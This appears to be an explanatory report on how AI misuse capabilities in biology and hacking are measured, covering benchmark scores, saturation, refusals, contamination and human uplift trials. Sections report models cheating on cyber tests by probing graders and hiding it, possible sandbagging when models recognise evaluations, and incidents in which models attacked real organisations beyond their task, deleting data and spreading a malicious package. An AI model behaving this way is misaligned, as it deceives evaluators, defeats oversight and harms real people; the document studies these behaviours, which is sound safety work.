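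In a February 2026 address to the Canadian House of Commons, quoted by Zhang, the computer scientist David Krueger said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A success shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. The staged approach allows for this by using tests much easier than the real task, so that even a model somewhat better than its score would still be unable to do the real task. But Zhang reports that Anthropic warned, also in February 2026, that clearly ruling out the next level of weapons-related capability might soon be "difficult or impossible".

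### Biology scores

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many include an image (172 of 279 in the version Reflection used). Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025, and three Anthropic models scored between 55% and 59% in 2026.

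SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers more routine laboratory knowledge. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, tests biology research skills such as reading figures, correcting protocols and working with DNA sequences. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The published version omits the most sensitive material, so its questions cover knowledge that is only close to what an attacker would need.

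| Test | Questions | Expert score | Early score | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 originally | 22.1% on average | o3: 43.8% (2025) | Mythos 5: 59%; Mythos 5.1: 58%; Opus 5: 55% |
| MBCT | 200 | Median below 33% | | Kimi K3: 59.3%; Beam: 48.5% |
| LAB-Bench | Over 2,400 | About 60% to 79% on several categories | Leading models below experts in most categories (2024) | Absent from Anthropic's and Reflection's weapons tests |
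| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | None published with the test | GPT-4: 82% (2024) | Absent from Anthropic's and Reflection's weapons tests |

GPT-4 already answered most of WMDP's biology questions correctly, which left little room to measure later progress and helps explain why developers have turned to other tests. On MBCT, all 13 models that Reflection tested scored above 43%, well above the expert figure. With only 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the 3-point gap between Beam and the next five models is weak evidence that those five know more molecular biology than Beam.

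The gaps between Anthropic's models on VCT are no more reliable. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Their lead over the virologists is much larger than these changes, but a model that doubles the experts' score is not necessarily a better virologist. The questions are unusually hard, the grading gives no partial credit, and laboratory work also takes manual skill. In Active Site's trial, novices with access to models that beat virologists on VCT were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it.

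Longer tests come closer to the work a real project would require. In two of Anthropic's, a model plans a complex virology project from start to finish. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. On Dyno's RNA task, the model's average results beat those of at least three-quarters of the human participants, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best person. Anthropic considers skill at this task necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so the result is an early warning rather than a measure of weapons capability.

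### From hacking puzzles to real software

Cybench, released in 2024, consists of 40 puzzles from capture-the-flag contests. Its human baseline is the fastest team's solving time in each contest, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the puzzles without guidance in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given Claude Mythos Preview 35 of the puzzles and that the model had solved each one in all ten attempts. This result is well above Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026.

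Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must break into one machine after another. The UK AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a range that represents a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute then built harder ranges, ending with Zero Energy, the better-defended network behind the National Cyber Security Centre's December warning. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

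Other tests use real software. In one that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the model receives crashes that an earlier model found in the Firefox browser and tries to turn them into working attacks. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model must itself find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and then exploit it.

| Test | Size | Earlier result | Late-2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | One simulated network | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: success in every completed run |
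| Firefox 147 | 250 attempts | Opus 5: 52.4%; Mythos 5: 88.4% | Mythos 5.1: 98.0% |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws, 410 attempts | | Mythos 5.1: 222 complete attacks (54%) |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 starting points in 228 projects | Top score: Opus 5, 4 times; Mythos 5, 13 times | Mythos 5.1: 17 times |

The OSS-Fuzz results show why a single hacking score can mislead. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each found at least a basic flaw in 79% to 80% of attempts, but the number of top scores ranged from 4 to 17. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though better than earlier Opus models at finding them. For a criminal who could buy details of a flaw, a model's ability to exploit flaws may matter more than its ability to find them.

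A high score on real software still doesn't necessarily mean that a model can successfully attack real users. The Firefox test removes some of the browser's normal defences and supplies the crashes. The OSS-Fuzz test provides no such clues, and even Mythos 5.1 gained full control of only about 2% of its targets. Models also improve so quickly that these figures can be out of date within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company published for it.

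### What saturated tests are still good for

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. Cybench is saturated, the Firefox test nearly is, and Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, for the same reason. Models could still score higher on VCT and MBCT, where the best scores are around 59%. But the main safety use of these two tests was to show that a model fell short of experts, and they can no longer do that for leading models.

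When every test is too easy for a model, evaluators cannot set an upper limit on what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including research tasks, and concluded that the tasks could not provide such a limit. METR had to rely partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. These tasks tested general research and software skills, but a misuse test that a model passes completely has the same problem.

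A saturated test can still rule out danger in weaker models, such as a small developer's model that fails most of Cybench. It can also reveal problems with an evaluation. If a model fails puzzles that its predecessor always solved, the cause may be a software fault, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. When models solve every puzzle, evaluators can still compare how much time and money each solution takes, which matters for criminals who want to attack many targets.

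Evaluators can also combine tests of different difficulty. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured the ability to build attacks on known flaws, so the index is a weaker measure of the ability to find new ones.

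### Weak elicitation and refusals

Weak elicitation makes scores too low. A model may give up early, run out of time or lack a tool that an attacker would have. On ExploitBench, Anthropic added an automatic message that told Mythos 5.1 to keep going whenever it stopped before finishing. The average number of completed steps rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16. The gain was small, but a determined attacker could do much more than add one message.

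Trivial faults can have the same effect. In Reflection's biology tests, models were instructed to begin their answers with a word followed by a placeholder containing a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading. It still gave no credit when a model used up its token limit before answering, so the scores of models that reason at length may be too low.

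Testers can also elicit more capability from a model than the actor in the threat profile could. If experts spend weeks building supporting software for a test, the score may be realistic for a state but too high for a novice, at least until someone publishes similar software.

Refusals can lower a model's score because the model may know an answer and decline to give it. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 35 of the others correctly. Its score is 35% if the evaluators count refusals as errors and 50% if they leave them out. The 50% figure would be too high if the model mostly refused questions it would have got wrong.

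Reflection reported both figures for the World-Class Biology test, but counted refusals as wrong on VCT and MBCT without reporting how many there were. This could understate the risk from open-weight models such as Beam, because users can train them to stop refusing. For tests that often trigger refusals, Anthropic instead uses a "helpful-only" version of a model, with its safeguards removed. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes refused or performed worse on dangerous biology tasks. It was also an earlier copy of the model, so its scores may not reflect improvements from later training.

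Testing the public product would be even more misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, and on most interfaces it passes flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, so its cyber scores are almost the same as Opus 4.8's. Those scores are useful for testing the safeguards, but they would badly understate what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model.

### Leaked answers and cheating

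Scores are too high if the model's training data included questions from the test. Suppose a model can answer 40% of new questions, but 20% of a test's questions were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. It will score 52%. Cybench is vulnerable to this because its puzzles come from public contests, whose participants often publish their solutions. FutureHouse kept about a fifth of LAB-Bench private so that it could compare models' scores on published and unpublished questions.

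Unpublished data gives better protection. Dyno never released the sequences in its RNA task, and another of its tests uses 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus shell that companies use in gene therapy. Anthropic is confident that its models could not have learned these answers in training. The OSS-Fuzz test has a similar advantage because the software is fully patched and the model has to find a flaw itself.

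A model can also get an answer by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer running the test or probed the grading software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others.

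A model that cheated successfully would get credit for an attack it never carried out. The institute uses another model to flag suspicious behavior and reads transcripts before publishing scores, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results. It can't just ask the models, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. Careful review can't always make a result usable, since the institute notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

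Better test design also helps. ExploitBench reruns each attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so an attack that depends on a leaked memory address fails. But discarding every cheating attempt could hide important evidence, because a model that breaks into the grading software has shown real hacking skill, even if the test was meant to measure a different skill.

### Mistakes by the grader

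Grading errors can make a score too high or too low. Anthropic has used a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of the ten targets. But the automatic grader could reject designs that would work and accept others that would have no biological effect. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a working design.

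False passes inflate a score most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a grader passes all of those successes but also 5% of the failures. The reported success rate is 9.75%, nearly twice the true one. If the model succeeded in 80% of its attempts, the reported rate would be 81%.

The choice of grader can bias scores. ExploitGym, a set of 869 flaws in real software, uses a model to judge whether each successful attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's published results, the model under test was its own judge. The researchers had compared this kind of judge with experts' decisions, and software separately confirmed that the model had retrieved the flag that proves an attack succeeded, so the judge could not count a failed attack as a success. It could still wrongly accept an attack that used a different flaw. A separate judge would make comparisons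 between models more reliable.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might behave differently from how it behaves in real use. For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which would make a score too low. Recognition alone does not show that a model sandbagged, because it can recognise an obviously artificial task, such as a capture-the-flag puzzle, and still perform as well as it can.

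UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it follows instructions or tries to avoid oversight. Because the result did not come from a test of misuse capability, it does not show how much recognizing an evaluation changes scores in biology or hacking.

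Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's review of its model Mythos 5.2, which looked at the model's internal activity during behavioral tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

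An experiment can answer that question by changing only what the model is told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

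If the effect is real, it could make some capability scores more accurate, since a model that cheats less gets fewer undeserved points. But the same sensitivity would be dangerous if it made a model do worse on weapons questions it recognised as a test. Evaluators could check for this by running a test with and without such a sentence, or by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score rises suspiciously fast. An unexpectedly lower score than the previous model's would also be a reason to investigate.

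### When a test reaches real systems

Cyber tests can themselves cause harm, because testers instruct a capable model to attack a target, usually with its safeguards switched off. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

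The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real.

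When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought the models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In reruns of the Mythos 5 case, making the surroundings look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

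A separate incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

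The incidents show that models can break into some real systems without step-by-step human help, so their success in simulations is not just a product of artificial targets. But the incidents don't provide a success rate, because nobody chose the real targets to represent ordinary or well-defended organisations, or counted the other systems the models could have tried and failed to enter. Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, but that figure doesn't measure how often its attacks succeeded. The incidents also can't show how much the model would help a criminal, because no criminal was using it and its usual safeguards were off.

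The response to the incidents may make future scores harder to interpret. The UK institute had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned tests before resuming most of its testing in the autumn. These measures protect outsiders, but a model with restricted internet access may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. Evaluators can reduce this gap by giving the model saved copies of the websites and tools it would need, though they have to guess in advance which ones to include.

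## Trials that compare people with and without a model

An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with a model to similar people who attempt it without one. The result depends on the participants as well as the model, because they have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work, as a real attacker would. Automated tests instead measure what a model can do when evaluators operate it.

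### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat profile, such as novices with little laboratory experience, and randomly assign each person to work with or without the model. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might choose the model and do better because of their motivation. Random assignment tends to spread skill and motivation evenly, so a large difference between large groups probably comes from the model.

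The control group normally has the internet but no language models, so the result is an estimate of what the model adds to existing tools. Researchers have to enforce the ban on language models, because search engines now answer many questions with AI. They should also blind the graders to which group produced each piece of work. They can't blind the participants, who know whether they are using a chatbot, so participants' expectations may account for some of the measured effect.

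Researchers also name one main outcome in advance, preferably in a public registration. If they measured 20 outcomes and the model affected none of them, on average one would still look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Many trials report a risk ratio. The term comes from medicine, and "risk" here just means the share of people who succeed:

risk ratio = (share who succeed with the model) / (share who succeed without it)

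A risk ratio of 1 means the model had no effect, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. The 95% interval around the ratio shows roughly which values fit the data. Some trials instead report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The two ratios are similar when success is rare, but if success rises from 50% to 75%, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3.

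### The first trials

Early evidence came from a 2023 classroom exercise in which students without scientific training got dual-use information from chatbots. The exercise had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They also describe a trial, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.64; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered some teams.

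OpenAI's trial of the same year had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain among experts fits the argument that people with some training can benefit more from a model.

In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot that tested laboratory work instead of written plans, with about ten employees who had no laboratory experience. The group with a model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial of that size can detect only extreme effects. With five people per group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant.

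### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It found less uplift than most forecasters had expected. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

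The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to a group that also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four of its members later reported using such tools occasionally. Excluding these four people did not change the conclusions.

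Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also had a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring RNA. Two couriers, who took no part in grading or analysis, collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together before anyone assessed them.

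The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
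| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the main outcome, the interval extends from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate with a model to a rate 2.6 times as high. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

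The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. That comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the groups are no longer exactly those formed by random assignment, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

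They also divided the work into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models reached every step except the end of DNA assembly. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that models helped people get started and progress further, which the all-or-nothing outcome would not show.

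After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned, combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is above 1, even though fewer people finished the sequence with language models than without them, because the statistical model also draws on the other tasks. These results make a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but do not show whether there was a modest one.

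### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with a model to finish the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The tasks were much harder than pilot tests had suggested.

A common formula for the number of people needed in each group is

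n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317

The trial would have needed about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as it had. Even the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which can detect only a benefit, would have required about 250. If the true risk ratio were 1.32, a two-sided test would need about 2,500 people per group.

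The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if models had doubled the odds, a non-significant result was more likely than a significant one, so the trial is not enough evidence to conclude that models did not help.

Detecting a difference on easier outcomes takes fewer participants, but often still more than a trial has. For example, detecting the observed difference in cell culture with 80% power would take about 200 participants per group.

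### Larger gains at a computer

A trial of written and coding tasks found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices tasks from eight biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models got about 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

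The share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, so 3.4 is the better number to compare with a risk ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts without models averaged 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% with only the internet, while experts scored 31%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25%, below the experts' 33%.

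Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with models, in a single attempt and without a person to ask follow-up questions. More than 80% of the novices with models tried to check the answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some novices probably rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it.

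People working with models beat models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields (28% to 21% for the best model). This result is less certain because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the question sets, alternating between having models and not having them. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, mostly attempted one coding or long-form task each, randomly assigned to be done with or without models. The results on questions therefore reflect the habits of only ten people, though each answered many questions. The gap between the groups is large enough that the small number of people probably casts more doubt on its size than on whether it exists.

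### Why the two trials differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to base this kind of risk assessment on empirical evidence. Chance could explain part of the difference between their results, because the ranges overlap slightly. The lower end of the computer trial's interval corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.4, and the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task extends up to 2.6. But the central estimates are far apart, at about 3.4 for the computer trial and 1.4 for the laboratory trial, and there are several possible reasons for this.

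Some of the failures in the laboratory trial came from a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of hands-on skill. DNA assembly, where models seemed to help least, begins with choosing the right fragments and reagents on a computer, and the models often got these choices wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. The models' benefit was clearest in cell culture, a manual task that requires keeping cells sterile and judging their health by eye. Laboratory work does take hands-on skill that a chatbot can describe but not transfer. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the manual steps.

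Poor use of the models could also reduce uplift. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. Novices in the computer trial also used models badly and still gained a lot, so poor use can explain the gap only if it reduces uplift more in a laboratory. That is plausible, since someone who follows bad advice there may lose several days before noticing.

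A model's small benefit on each task can compound over a long project, but only if the model helps with every part. If a model raised the success rate by 25% at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would nearly double, because 1.25³ is 1.95. In the laboratory trial, 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without. Five of those nine also completed the DNA assembly, but only four of the 14 did. These numbers are too small to show whether DNA assembly held back the group with models or the difference was due to chance.

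On a long virology task in the computer trial, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. This is weak evidence that models help less with long projects, because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching a model could have done, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. It does limit how well either trial's results apply today, since later models make fewer mistakes and people have had more practice using models.

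The most convincing explanation for the difference is that models could do more of the computer task than of the laboratory task by themselves. In the computer trial, a model could often supply the whole answer, and about 80% of the novices with models received direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, novices still had to do the physical work after getting an answer. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. If this explanation is right, uplift in the laboratory could grow quickly once models can control equipment or guide a novice through live video, neither of which Hong and colleagues tested.

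### Amazon's test of attack plans

Some trials test planning, a step between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran one of the largest of these trials, on a model Amazon had not yet released. They recruited people with a little relevant education, typically at least one college course but no completed degree in the subject. The participants produced 527 usable sets of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Each scenario specified the target, the type of weapon and the budget.

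The trial distinguishes generative uplift, where a model helps someone create a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. In each field, one group planned with only the internet on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Another group used only the internet, and a third used the model from the start. To estimate generative uplift, the researchers compared the third group's plans with all the plans made on the first day without the model. To estimate revisionist uplift, they compared each person's plan before and after revision.

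The 67 expert graders did not know who had used the model. Each plan received four to six assessments, which covered its technical accuracy and completeness, chance of success and chance of escaping detection. Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria for material uplift before the trial. An improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and had to be at least 10% of the scale. It had to meet these conditions both for creating plans and for revising them.

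| Field | Material uplift | Plans rated as having expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

Only the radiological field met the criteria. In the chemical field, experts rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's or better, but the plans were not materially better than those made with the internet alone. A developer that assessed only the advice would have reached a different conclusion about the model.

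The strict criteria make false alarms unlikely but could miss real effects. Each comparison for generative uplift involved about 45 people with the model and 90 without. With groups of that size, an effect must be at least about half a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected, and correcting for the many measures tested raises that threshold. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

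Some of the estimated revisionist uplift could have come from having more time on the second day, because nobody revised a plan without the model. A group that revised with only the internet would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of extra time. Extra time alone could not have produced the radiological finding, because the criteria also required generative uplift.

Amazon responded by updating its content filters and adding training against the radiological risks it had found. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds when they retested it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success in the table are expert judgments.

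### Trials with experts and newer models

Developers also run trials before release, usually with far fewer people. Anthropic's early trials tested how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, these trials had only about 8 to 10 participants. They showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection in May 2025.

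Anthropic has since tested people with PhDs in biology. In a 2025 trial, experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a plan for reconstructing a virus scored nearly twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar virology trial and another on catastrophic scenarios. In the virology trial, experts earned an average of 64% of the available points with the model and 37% without it.

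The virology graders also counted critical failures, which averaged 4.3 per plan with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, so its worse result suggests either that newer models don't always help more or that trials this small are too noisy to rank the models.

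Counting the critical failures in each plan gives earlier warning of progress than counting perfect plans, which can easily miss it. If failures occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, an average of 6.6 failures per plan would leave about 0.14% of plans with none, and an average of 4.3 would leave about 1.4%. Despite this tenfold increase, a trial with a few dozen participants would probably produce no perfect plans in either case.

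Trials with models from late 2026 are rare. In November, Reflection reported that Beam gave novices no material uplift over Kimi K3 in a small trial of planning. Because the comparison group had another capable model, the trial estimates what Beam adds to existing open-weight models and gives little evidence about how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. Reflection also had laboratory trials under way.

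No laboratory trial of experts appears to have been published, although experts may be the first people a model helps past the last barrier to misuse. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial with novices, explains in a METR post why trials with experts are harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The work also needs closer oversight, because skilled participants might produce something dangerous. Righetti recommends starting pilots now. Active Site also suggests that its method could be repeated with people such as PhD students.

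### Running better trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these trials. It asks researchers to show that the outcome they measure reflects the skill they care about, that the model caused any difference, and that the statistics support the claim. It also asks them to state which people, tasks and models the result applies to, and to publish enough detail for others to check it.

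Many of the difficulties are specific to AI. Participants in the control group may secretly use chatbots, which would make the measured uplift too small. A company may update its model during the trial, so that participants in the same group receive different help. The guidelines recommend monitoring what people use and keeping the model version the same where possible. Hong and colleagues monitored use but deliberately added new models as they came out. This made the trial more realistic, but its result can't be attributed to any single model.

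The guidelines also propose a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. This would reduce false alarms, but a trial would need about 540 people per group instead of 320 to detect the doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. For a safety decision, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm, so a developer might reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to draw a firm conclusion. The guidelines put more weight on estimating the size of an effect, with its interval, than on whether it passes a significance test.

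Time is the hardest constraint on these trials. Preparing and running the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was in progress. A developer usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check how well the cheaper automated tests predict uplift. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model once participants have been recruited is fairly cheap.

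This schedule works only if a developer can strengthen a model's protection when a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. Righetti notes that developers can't do this after an irreversible release. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing the weights, or would have to rely on trials of similar models and leave a wide margin for error.

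## Testing whether safeguards hold

A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts or restricting access. Evaluators often test capabilities with safeguards off, but customers get the model with them on, so evaluators need to measure the risk from the deployed service separately.

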